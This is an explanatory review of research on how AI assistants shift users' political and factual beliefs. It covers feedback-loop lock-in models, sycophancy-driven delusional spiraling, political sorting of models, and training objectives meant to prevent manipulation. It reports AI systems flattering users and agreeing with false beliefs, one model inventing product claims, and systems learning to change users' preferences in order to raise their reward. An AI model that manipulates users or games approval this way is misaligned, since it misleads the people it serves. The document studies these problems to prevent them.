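Political conversations with assistants are uncommon. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week of September 2026, in which 0.51% of conversations with Claude in the United States concerned elections or voting, and about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, someone with ten conversations a week would have one of these broader conversations about every twelve days, but a few people probably account for many of them. Those people tend to be politically engaged,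 and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

Other features of the eight-week experiment could make its estimate too low. It tested only one policy, but a general habit, such as agreeing or stressing benefits over drawbacks, would affect every subject a person raised. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, but training can make a model more persuasive than instructions alone. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive messages, which could have made them wary.

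The main uncertainty is whether small effects accumulate. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people who repeatedly interacted with a biased AI became more biased themselves, but it did not study political opinions. The results on UBI and social media suggest that effects fade instead. If half of an effect disappeared each month, equal monthly exposures would never add up to more than twice the effect of one.

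Velez and colleagues acknowledge that even a shift as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. That applies more to an assistant that consistently favors one side than to one that agrees with each user and so pushes the two sides apart.

### An eight-week experiment on agreement

None of these experiments on agreement tests political opinions over months of ordinary use. One that did could use the design of Velez and colleagues with the instruction reversed. One assistant would support any view the user expressed on a chosen set of policies, and another would present both sides. A third group would use an unmodified assistant, to show where existing products fall between the two.

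The analysis would have to measure movement towards each person's original side, since an ordinary average would let opposite shifts cancel. Let s be 1 for someone who initially supports a policy and −1 for someone who opposes it, and let b₀ and b₁ be their support before and after. The outcome is then the average of

s(b₁ − b₀),

compared between the groups. The comparison is essential because people who give extreme answers in one survey tend to give milder ones in the next, whatever happens in between. The survey should also ask how certain people are, because someone who already strongly agrees can't move any further on a five-point scale.

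Such an experiment would need to be large. The standard error in the UBI experiment was 0.018, which gave it 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations, or 2.8 standard errors. Detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations with the same power would require roughly 5,600 people to complete the final survey, compared with 2,566 in the UBI experiment. To test the effect of user approval itself, the experiment would have to use two versions of an assistant, one trained with user ratings and one trained without them, in place of the instructions.

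## Feedback loops between a model and all its users

When developers train an assistant on its users' reactions, part of the next round of training data comes from people whose opinions the assistant has already changed. This is a form of auto-induced distributional shift. The persuasion experiments measured a single pass, from the assistant to the user. In a loop, the next version learns the changed opinions and passes them on to other users, so a small change could grow. The loop needs only a model that picks up its users' beliefs and users who believe the model, so it can occur without the incentive described in premise 4.

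### The lock-in model

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worked out in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* when such a loop leads to lock-in, where a possibly false belief becomes dominant in a population and resists contrary evidence. Their model has N participants, one assistant and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, every participant takes a measurement with some random error. A participant's private belief is the average of their own measurements. Their aggregate belief also includes what they have heard from others.

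Each belief has a precision, defined as 1 divided by its variance, which measures how confident the participant is. If each measurement adds one unit of precision, a private belief has precision t after t rounds. By Bayes' theorem, someone with two independent estimates should add their precisions and average the estimates, weighting each by its precision.

Users hear only from the assistant, and the assistant hears from all of them. Let u be the precision of a user's aggregate belief after t rounds and a the precision of the assistant's. The assistant multiplies each user's stated precision by λ₁ before adding it to its own, and each user multiplies the assistant's by λ₂. A value of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and 0.1 means counting it at a tenth. In the next round the precisions are

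a′ = (t + 1) + (N − 1)λ₁u

u′ = (t + 1) + λ₂a.

Adding precisions is correct only for independent evidence, and this evidence isn't independent. The assistant's belief already contains what the user told it earlier, but the user treats it as a second opinion and so counts the same evidence twice. The user then reports the inflated confidence to the assistant, which counts it again. Putting the first equation into the second gives the user's precision after two rounds:

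u″ = (t + 2) + λ₂(t + 1) + (N − 1)λ₁λ₂u.

The recycled confidence is therefore multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ every two rounds. If this factor is below 1, the recycled confidence shrinks and new measurements keep their influence. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while a user's own measurements add only one unit per round.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the aggregate beliefs converge to the truth with probability 1 if the factor is at most 1, and with probability 0 if it is greater. In the published theorem they state this result for the private mean, but their proof concerns the aggregate belief. The private mean is an average of a user's own measurements, so it converges to the truth whatever the assistant does.

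With 101 participants, the threshold is a trust of 0.1 in each direction. The table shows the results of the equations for values above and below it.

| | Trust of 0.09 each way | Trust of 0.11 each way |
|---|---|---|
| (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ | 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81 | 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21 |
| Measurements by all participants after 100 rounds | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| Precision of one user's aggregate belief after 100 rounds | about 520 | about 830,000 |
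| Long-run result | Convergence to the truth | Lock-in |

At 0.09, double counting does little harm because users still claim less confidence than the group's combined evidence would justify, but at 0.11 they claim about 80 times too much.

### Why early errors persist

In an ordinary average, an early error fades because each new measurement reduces its share. Above the threshold, early errors persist. With a trust of 0.11, recycled confidence grows by about 10% per round, so each round of measurements influences the final belief about 10% less than the round before. The first 10 rounds determine about 61% of the final belief and the first 24 about 90%, however long people keep measuring.

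Under the theorem, the final belief counts as false if it differs from the truth at all, so the error may be tiny. In this example, the early rounds contain hundreds of measurements with independent errors, which largely cancel out. The group typically ends up only about 0.03 of one measurement's standard error from the truth. But by round 100 its members are as confident as if the typical error were 0.001. The outcome would be much worse if most people made the same mistake at the start, perhaps because the first report about a new disease was wrong. Averaging wouldn't remove a shared error, and later evidence would arrive too late to correct it.

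### How much depends on the assumptions

How easily a large population crosses the threshold depends on how the assistant combines its users' confidence. If it adds up their confidence without limit, a trust of 0.001 each way would be enough with a million users. If it averages their opinions, giving each a weight of 1/(N − 1), the factor reduces to λ₂, and lock-in requires users to trust the assistant's stated confidence more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows. Nobody has measured λ₁ or λ₂ for a real assistant.

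Qiu and colleagues prove that lock-in still happens when trust differs between users and changes slowly, as long as the sum of the products λ₁λ₂ over all users stays above some constant greater than 1. A sharp loss of trust could prevent lock-in. If users halved their trust after catching the assistant in a confident mistake, the factor would fall from 1.21 to about 0.6. It would fall by the same amount if, before the next training round, users forgot half of what the assistant had said. The small and apparently short-lived opinion changes measured in everyday use are therefore evidence against lock-in.

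Users in the model check the facts by taking a new measurement every round. This checking fails because the weight of the measurements barely grows, while the recycled confidence grows very rapidly. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) models people who always give their original opinion a fixed weight. An AI edits the posts these people read on a social network, moving each one slightly towards its own position. In tests of nine language models, such edits leaned in particular directions, for example in favour of gun control, even though the researchers had told the models to preserve the writer's meaning.

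Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives that original opinion a weight of 0.2. The AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.8, so a post at 0.5 comes out at 0.53. The average opinion x settles where

x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1 × 0.8),

which gives about 0.586. A nudge of 0.03 has grown into a shift of 0.086, because people pass on what they have absorbed and the AI edits it again. The shift then stops, because the original opinions keep pulling people back. The AI in this model has a fixed bias and doesn't learn from its users.

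In the lock-in model, new users help prevent lock-in only if they report their opinions before consulting the assistant. Those who consult it first would hear its very confident belief and adopt it. If a fraction f of the reports in each round came from people who had not yet consulted it, the factor would fall to (1 − f)(N − 1)λ₁λ₂. To reduce the factor from 1.21 to below 1, these people would have to supply more than 17% of the reports.

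An assistant may also have sources of truth other than its users. In the equations, it gets one measurement per round, which is too little to prevent lock-in. A model that learns mathematics or programming by checking proofs and running code has far more outside evidence. Qiu and colleagues list such abilities among the forces against lock-in, but there is no comparable test for an opinion about immigration.

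*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a feedback loop can distort beliefs even without runaway confidence. In its model, each person starts with one piece of evidence, then repeatedly averages what they hear from their contacts and from an AI. The AI's output is an average of its own previous output and the population's current beliefs. Everyone eventually agrees, and the paper compares this consensus with the average of all the original evidence.

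An AI that updates slowly can bring the consensus closer to that average across a wide range of social networks. If it updates too quickly, no weighting of its training data reliably does this, because the AI keeps learning opinions that it has just influenced and that members of the larger group have already reinforced in one another. Having several local systems, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, improves learning compared with having none. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. Frequent retraining on live use, which Cursor already does for code, could therefore be riskier for an assistant that people consult about contested questions.

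### A simulated population and a year of ChatGPT use

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people and an authority they consulted. Each person began with an opinion from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, for instance on whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority saw the group's opinions and stated one of its own, and the people then updated theirs. Opinions converged on all four topics, usually near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, an evenly divided group ended around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

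The instructions made this result more likely. They described the authority as an expert and specified how much each person should trust it. Everyone had to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words, without calling the issue complex. No new evidence entered the discussion, and the topics had no agreed answer, so the simulation shows a loss of diversity rather than convergence on a falsehood.

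For evidence from real users, the researchers turned to WildChat, which covers about a year of ChatGPT use by 167,062 people. They extracted some 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and general ones nearer the root. They then drew pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch containing both. If |T| is the number of concepts in the whole tree and |B| the number in that branch, the diversity of the messages is

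D = 1 − log E[|T| / |B|] / log |T|,

where E averages over the pairs. D is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. The main analysis covered concepts to do with morality, politics or religion.

Diversity on these subjects fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also checked whether the trend turned downward when a new version replaced an old one, since most other influences would change gradually. It did at all three replacements they could test, but for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo update, four of the five alternative measures showed no significant downturn. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline in the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

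These results are weak evidence for a loop. A new version may change what people ask about because it is better at some tasks than others, whether or not its developers trained it on users' opinions. Also, the analysis measured the range of subjects in people's messages, and someone can write about fewer subjects without changing their mind about any of them. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain what caused the drops and recommend randomized experiments.

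### An experiment with people

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested part of the loop in the laboratory. They briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it classified sets as "more sad" 65% of the time.

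The researchers then showed the classifier's answers to a new group of 50 people, who had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time on their own. Their rate rose to 61% by the last block of trials. Participants judged each set before seeing the classifier's answer, so they had absorbed the bias and weren't just copying. When people learned from other people, the bias didn't grow. The rate rose to only about 55% when participants thought the AI was a person, or thought a person was an AI. Both the AI's more consistent bias and people's trust in AI therefore seem to contribute to the effect.

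The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, it reproduced that bias, but when they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it chose "more sad" every time. If the pictures don't help to predict the labels, always choosing the more common label gives the best score. Ratings of political answers may be similarly noisy, so training could turn a slight majority preference into a uniform answer.

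The experiment didn't complete the loop, because nobody retrained the classifier on the second group's answers. It also didn't test how long the bias lasted. A related experiment showed that the same process can help. People who worked with an accurate algorithm became better at judging the motion of dots on a screen.

### A loop within one person's conversations

A loop can also form between an assistant and a single user. With N = 2, the lock-in factor is λ₁λ₂, so a trust of 0.11 each way gives only 0.012. Such a loop needs an assistant that, like a sycophantic one, gives its user's opinion far more weight than an assistant learning from millions of people would.

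Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated such conversations with a user who reasons perfectly from what she believes about the chatbot. She wants to know whether a claim, such as that vaccines are safe, is true, and she starts at 50%. In the simulation it is true. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to her current confidence in it.
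2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. Each supports the claim with probability 3/5, but would do so with probability 2/5 if the claim were false.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial reply picks one at random. A sycophantic reply says whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' theorem, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

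Each reply multiplies the odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other, so twelve more replies for one side than the other are enough to take her from 50% to over 99%. The loop arises in the first step, because a user who leans towards a falsehood states it more often and so receives more support for it.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. The rate was significantly higher even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, and it reached 50% when all were. The other half of those users became sure of the truth, but only because they happened to lean that way early on.

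A chatbot that never invents facts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because it can still choose which facts to mention. When the user states the false opinion, the chance that at least one of the two facts supports it is 1 − 0.6² = 64%, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. If every reply is sycophantic and her confidence in the truth falls below about 29%, each reply is more likely than not to move her further from the truth, even though it is accurate.

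Warning the user also helps. A user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, and estimates how sycophantic it is from its replies, is misled much less often. Moderate sycophancy still misleads her more than impartial replies would, but she can recognize sycophancy when it is very frequent. It is harder for her to detect that a chatbot is selecting true facts than that it is making up false ones.

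The simulated user discusses one claim for 100 rounds and has no source of information except the chatbot, whereas most people have other sources and other interests. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to an agreeable chatbot didn't become more certain over time. The simulation fits the rare long conversations that end in delusion better than it fits everyday use.

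Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar model on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three must be even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were, and the chatbot gave another example. Only 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 without special instructions found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw randomly chosen sets of even numbers. Confidence rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale in the first group and fell by 57 in the second. The task took about five minutes and involved nothing that participants cared about, so the effect on political beliefs could be quite different.

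Batista and Griffiths also prove that a chatbot of this kind leaves the population's beliefs unchanged on average. Suppose 70% of users favour one explanation and 30% another, and the chatbot gives each user examples that fit the explanation they favour. The split stays at 70 to 30, but everyone becomes more certain.

### Shared opinions and entrenched ones

A feedback loop can make people's views more alike or entrench their differences, depending on whose feedback affects whose answers. If a company pools everyone's feedback and gives everyone the same answers, opinions should move closer together, as they did in the 100-person simulation. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites a finding that nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral on contested questions after prolonged use of language models. However, people can write neutral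 essays without having neutral opinions. If an assistant instead adapts to each user, people can keep their separate views and become more certain of them, as the simulated users did with a sycophantic chatbot.

Competing companies make a third outcome possible, in which each model learns from a different political audience. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, cite an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and Democrats more likely to choose Claude. For each model they tested, they trained one copy on simulated feedback from an audience that was 90% Democratic and another on simulated feedback from an audience that was 90% Republican. The two copies then gave different answers to 12% to 41% of new survey questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the model. In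 every run, the differences went in the expected political direction on average.

The researchers chose an extreme split and strong training to make the effect visible. With weaker training, the two models they tested differed on only 3% to 4% of questions. Pooling the feedback also reduced disagreement, from 31.9% to 3.8% in a test on a smaller model.

Törnberg and colleagues then simulated 5,000 users who repeatedly chose among four models by political fit, while each model moved towards the opinions of its users. Small initial differences between the models grew when users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. Randomly reassigning the feedback among the models largely stopped this. The researchers haven't tested whether real users would notice the differences that training created and switch models because of them.

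A model trained on pooled feedback can still give different users different answers. In an exploratory test, Törnberg and colleagues trained models on an equal mix of Democratic and Republican preferences, with each user's party stated. Mistral-7B then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of new questions, while Qwen2.5-1.5B hardly did so. An assistant that had inferred its users' politics might reinforce existing divisions on familiar party issues while giving everyone the same slant on newer questions, where a user's politics is a poor guide to which answer they would prefer.

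## Which belief changes are unwanted, and training objectives that avoid them

People consult an assistant to learn things, so an assistant that never changed their beliefs would be useless. To prevent unwanted changes, a developer needs a standard to distinguish them from welcome ones and a training objective that implements it. The user's own judgement is the obvious standard, but the assistant may already have changed it.

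### Which version of the user to satisfy

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses a recommender and an imaginary user called Bob to illustrate the difficulty. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and the first one he sees is worth −100 to him. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which each one is worth +100. Suppose leaving him alone is worth zero.

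Let θ_t be Bob's state of mind at step t, including his beliefs and preferences, and let R(a, θ) be the value of recommendation a to someone in state θ. The table shows the total value of recommending three conspiracy theories in a row to Bob, as judged by Bob at different times.

| Whose view counts | Value of each recommendation | Total | What the recommender learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | R(a_t, θ_t) | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | To convert him |
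| Bob at the end | R(a_t, θ_T) | 3 × 100 = 300 | To convert him |
| Bob at the start | R(a_t, θ₀) | 3 × (−100) = −300 | To leave him alone |

Bob's initial preferences protect him here only because he disliked conspiracy theories. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same objective would keep him one and draw him back if he began to lose interest.

Serving someone's initial preferences can also change the person. In another of the paper's examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He comes to hate life as a poet, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have wanted it to.

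The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either permits harmful influence in some case or is so cautious that the system can do very little. It also points out that the same influence can look desirable when the same numbers describe a different situation. Suppose Bob at first resents reading about the evidence for a medical treatment, and later values it. Many people would want the system to keep showing him the evidence, so the mathematics alone can't determine whether his earlier or later preferences should count.

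### Rewarding only immediate reactions

A recommender that counts only the next reaction would never show the original Bob a conspiracy theory, because the first one loses 100 points. Training on immediate reactions removes the reward for influence that takes several steps to work. It needs no model of what users believe, so it is the easiest of these objectives to adopt.

A short horizon can also hide harm. Clickbait raises engagement at first but erodes trust over time, so a system can learn to avoid it only if it counts later reactions. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) raises a similar concern about chatbots that seek a relationship with the user. These chatbots are most appealing in single interactions, where developers usually collect preferences.

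This objective also doesn't prevent incidental shifts. A user who likes agreement rewards it immediately, and myopic recommenders changed their simulated users without any incentive to do so. The objective makes the assistant less useful because it can't learn from delayed benefits, such as a difficult exercise that a student appreciates only after the exam.

*MONA* (2025) describes a way to recover some of that foresight. Each step earns

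r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. A tutoring assistant could earn credit for the difficult exercise because the overseer expects it to help. Training never uses the later rewards themselves, so a plan that works by changing the user earns nothing extra unless the overseer approves of its steps. The overseer must still decide which changes in a student's beliefs count as progress.

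### Initial views and a fixed user model

A developer can respect a user's initial views by scoring every later answer against a fixed model of the user's original preferences. As with recommenders, this removes the reward for changing those preferences. This approach suits a user who has thought carefully about a goal and wants help sticking to it.

Training a system on a model of the user's initial views works badly for people who have reason to change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on a model of Charlie as he was then would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

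Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled the cost of anchoring people to their past. Conditions in the world change at a steady rate, and a person's values have to keep up. At each step the person closes a fraction w of the gap between their values and the ones that suit current conditions. The assistant pulls them a fraction α of the way back towards its model of their values, and updates that model at rate λ. In the long run, the person lags behind the world by

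(α + λ) / (λw)

steps.

With w = 0.05 and no pull from the assistant, the lag is 20 steps. If α and λ are both 0.1, the simulation's defaults, the lag doubles to 40. If the assistant updates its model at a tenth of that rate, the lag rises to 220. If the model never updates, the lag grows without limit, because the person's values move at a third of the world's speed.

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden change in conditions. People with a strongly anchored assistant remained poorly adapted to the new conditions, and kept using the assistant because it still matched their outdated values. The researchers assumed the pull towards past values rather than measuring it in real users, so the results show only how the drawbacks depend on one another.

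Updating the user model more often reduces the lag, but if the model learns from what users now say and do, an assistant can again raise its later scores by changing the users. Freezing the model also doesn't prevent incidental shifts in belief. If the user liked agreement when the developer built the model, the model will keep rewarding agreement, which may make the user more certain.

### Natural shifts and path-specific objectives

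Taking natural shifts as the baseline leaves room for people to grow. But their beliefs can go wrong without an assistant's influence, for instance when friends draw them into a conspiracy theory, and an assistant held to this standard would get no credit for helping them out of it. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where someone's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence. It suggests choosing the baseline to fit the setting, so an educational assistant might be compared with a human tutor.

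In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use a natural baseline to remove a system's incentive to change people. They call part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if designers can't easily say what state it should be in and a system could do harm by deliberately influencing it. Their objective gives the system credit for the effects of its actions except those that pass through the delicate part.

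In the earlier example of two conversations, the total score was R(a₁, b₀) + R(a₂, b₁), and the first answer could raise the second term by changing the user's belief to b₁. A path-specific objective replaces b₁ with the belief b* that the user would have had after a default answer:

R(a₁, b₀) + R(a₂, b*).

Since b* does not depend on a₁, changing what the user believes does not raise the first answer's score. The developer can estimate b* by simulating a trusted default system, by assuming a rule for how beliefs usually develop, or by holding the belief at its current value. Scoring against a frozen user model is a special case of the last method.

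Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the effect with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. A learner with the path-specific objective takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path, because it responds to changes it had no incentive to cause. Similarly, an assistant trained this way could adapt to a user who had changed their mind.

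The researchers also tested the objective in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed. All three ways of estimating the baseline slowed the drift in users' interests, with similar accuracy and less than 15% added to the training time. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, reduced drift at first but eventually increased it.

Some drift remained because the simulated users became more interested in anything they saw, so even random recommendations changed them. The method therefore removes the incentive to change users but does not prevent incidental shifts. Farquhar and colleagues say it is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people hear from many sources. The experiments on agreeable chatbots make this less reassuring, because agreement can make people more certain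 even when the chatbot has no incentive to do so.

The method would be much harder to apply to an assistant than to a simulation. The developer would have to observe users' beliefs, at least in part, and know how those beliefs affect ratings. Ordinary experiments can't identify these effects over several steps without further assumptions. Users also give a thumbs-up after the answer has had a chance to persuade them. Excluding that influence too would require estimating how they would have rated the answer if it had not changed their minds.

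### What users want to want

A penalty for changing people also applies to changes they welcome. For this reason, Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, reject natural baselines and path-specific objectives as complete solutions. They argue that a system has to know people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. One person may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, while another may dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them. A recommender that helped the second person come to like mushrooms would be changing them in a way they wanted.

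People can have similar wishes about their beliefs. A voter may want to understand the case against her position on immigration, even if that makes her less certain, but not want an assistant to make her less certain through repetition. Her wish is about how her views change, not where they end up, so it allows influence that would count as unwanted if we only compared her new views with her initial ones.

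Ashton and Franklin propose asking for consent before a recommendation changes someone, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. A system could also show people what it has inferred about them and let them correct it. Consent could in principle cover both incidental and incentivized shifts, since the user agrees to the effect regardless of its cause. But the system would have to predict the effect, which language models did only moderately well in the PUPPET study. Frequent warnings would also make an assistant tiresome to use.

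Ashton and Franklin acknowledge a deeper weakness in the standard, which is that a system could first change what people want to want and then obtain their sincere consent to everything else. They expect these meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a system could change them.

Many people say they don't want AI to deliberately influence them. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, because they wanted to make their own decisions or feared bias from designers, companies, governments or religious bodies. The other respondents may not have mentioned the subject, so the figure doesn't show that they would consent to influence. An assistant with no position of its own still wouldn't satisfy the 18% if its choice of facts favoured one side.

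### Approval after the outcome is known

Users often know more about an answer's quality after they have acted on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed a training method that collects feedback in hindsight. With ordinary feedback, a user who has just received shopping advice rates it partly on how well they expect the purchase to turn out, so the assistant can improve its rating by raising their expectations.

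Waiting for real purchases would be slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice could be unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences:

1. The assistant advises a simulated customer who needs a product with a particular feature.
2. The customer chooses one of three products or buys nothing.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" reveals the outcome, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution.
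4. The evaluator compares two such interactions in light of their outcomes, and training reinforces the better one.

The assistant's claims don't affect the outcome of a given choice, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. Even if the world model makes mistakes, the assistant can't exploit them by changing what it tells the customer.

When Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models on immediate feedback instead, customers' satisfaction rose but their actual results got worse. One model generated a false claim that two televisions had 8K resolution. The researchers then ran a study with 200 people to test models trained in both ways. In the table, actual benefit is −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product.

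| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Hindsight training barely lowered immediate approval, so a company could adopt it without making users much less satisfied. Immediate ratings would hardly have distinguished the two models, although the one trained on immediate feedback led people to much worse decisions. The advantage of hindsight training carried over to other tasks, but it was small on a test of sycophancy. The sycophancy rate was 66.7% after hindsight training, 70.0% after training on immediate feedback and 68.5% before either kind of training.

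A buyer can check a television's resolution, but a user who has become more sceptical of rent control has no comparable way to check whether they were right to change their mind. Asking them later then amounts to asking Bob after his conversion, and Claude users who had adopted false beliefs already tended to rate their conversations well. Hindsight feedback can therefore remove incentivized and incidental errors that users discover through experience, but it can reward lasting changes of opinion that they never get to test.

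*Constructive Alignment* includes a person's later approval as one of several limits on a system. It measures this approval by how much the person, at the end of some period, wishes the interaction had gone differently. The result depends on when the period ends, because someone may be delighted with an interaction after a week but regret it after a year.

### Accuracy and less weight on approval

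Accuracy is a clear standard in some cases where the other standards fail. It allows an assistant to completely overturn a user's belief that people use only a tenth of their brains, even if the user is attached to it, but not to encourage the belief because the user enjoys that. *Constructive Alignment* makes it a rule that errors in the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences should not be expected to grow. The rule doesn't cover moral disagreements, and the paper advises caution where the evidence is limited.

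An assistant can pass an accuracy test and still shift opinions through which facts it chooses and how it orders them, as GPT-4o's historical summaries did. An accuracy standard is therefore necessary on factual questions but weak at detecting political slant.

Developers can put accuracy ahead of pleasing users by giving approval less weight in the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how the reward affects agreement with false beliefs. In their idealized account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If answers that agree score Δ higher than answers that correct the user, and β measures how strongly training pursues the reward, then training multiplies the odds of agreement by

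e^(βΔ).

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and approval makes βΔ equal to 1. Training raises agreement to 54%, or to 41% if the weight on approval is halved. If the reward also includes an accuracy signal that favours correction by 0.6 on the same scale, agreement rises to 39% with full weight on approval but falls to 28% with half weight. Reducing the weight on approval thus works best when another signal detects the user's error.

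The result also depends on how often the model agrees before training. A model that agrees only 1% of the time would reach 2.7% with βΔ equal to 1. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes, training has little agreement to amplify. In their experiments, rewards favouring agreement were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they considered.

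They also derive a more targeted remedy, which subtracts a penalty from answers that agree with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement, and otherwise changes the trained model as little as possible. In the example without an accuracy signal, it would cancel the advantage of agreeing and leave the rate of agreement at 30%, but it would not remove the agreement that was there before training. A developer must also know which beliefs are false to apply it, and nobody can label them that way in a dispute about values. Penalizing all agreement instead would teach the model to contradict people who were right.

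In Meta's experiment with heart emojis, the chatbot earned fewer hearts but was more helpful when approval had a lower weight. Han and colleagues did not measure users' beliefs.

Giving user approval less weight in training should weaken both incentivized and incidental shifts, provided they arise because users approve of the answers. It does not correct a slant from pre-training or from the other training signals. If an AI judge gave higher scores to one side's arguments, a model trained on those scores could shift users' opinions even if users' reactions had no weight.

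### Agreement with structured deliberation

One test for political questions is whether an assistant changes opinions in the same direction as a fair discussion would. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares conversations with AI models to deliberative polls. In these polls, randomly sampled citizens state their opinions, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and then state their opinions again. People who disagree about a policy might still accept this as a fair way to change someone's mind.

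The researchers took 65 proposals on twelve topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Six of the topics concerned how AI chatbots should behave, and the others included taxes, benefits, voting and energy. They recruited 4,088 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked with it about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone.

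Across the proposals, the average change in opinion after a conversation correlated positively with the change in the original poll, for both the American political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). People who had talked about travel showed no such correlation, so discussing the proposals seems to have caused it.

Unlike the polls, the models did not bring people closer together. On the political questions, the spread of opinions, measured by the standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 0.11 after conversations with a model but fell by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed with the models. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, since a chatbot is more likely than a person with opposing views to tell people what they want to hear. But the evidence that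 the conversations increased the spread is weak, because the difference from the travel group was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

The direction of the average change is an incomplete standard. Suppose a poll moves everyone one point towards a proposal, while an assistant moves supporters three points towards it and an equal number of opponents one point away. The average change is the same, but only the assistant has driven the two groups further apart. A fuller comparison would also match the spread and the movement of each group.

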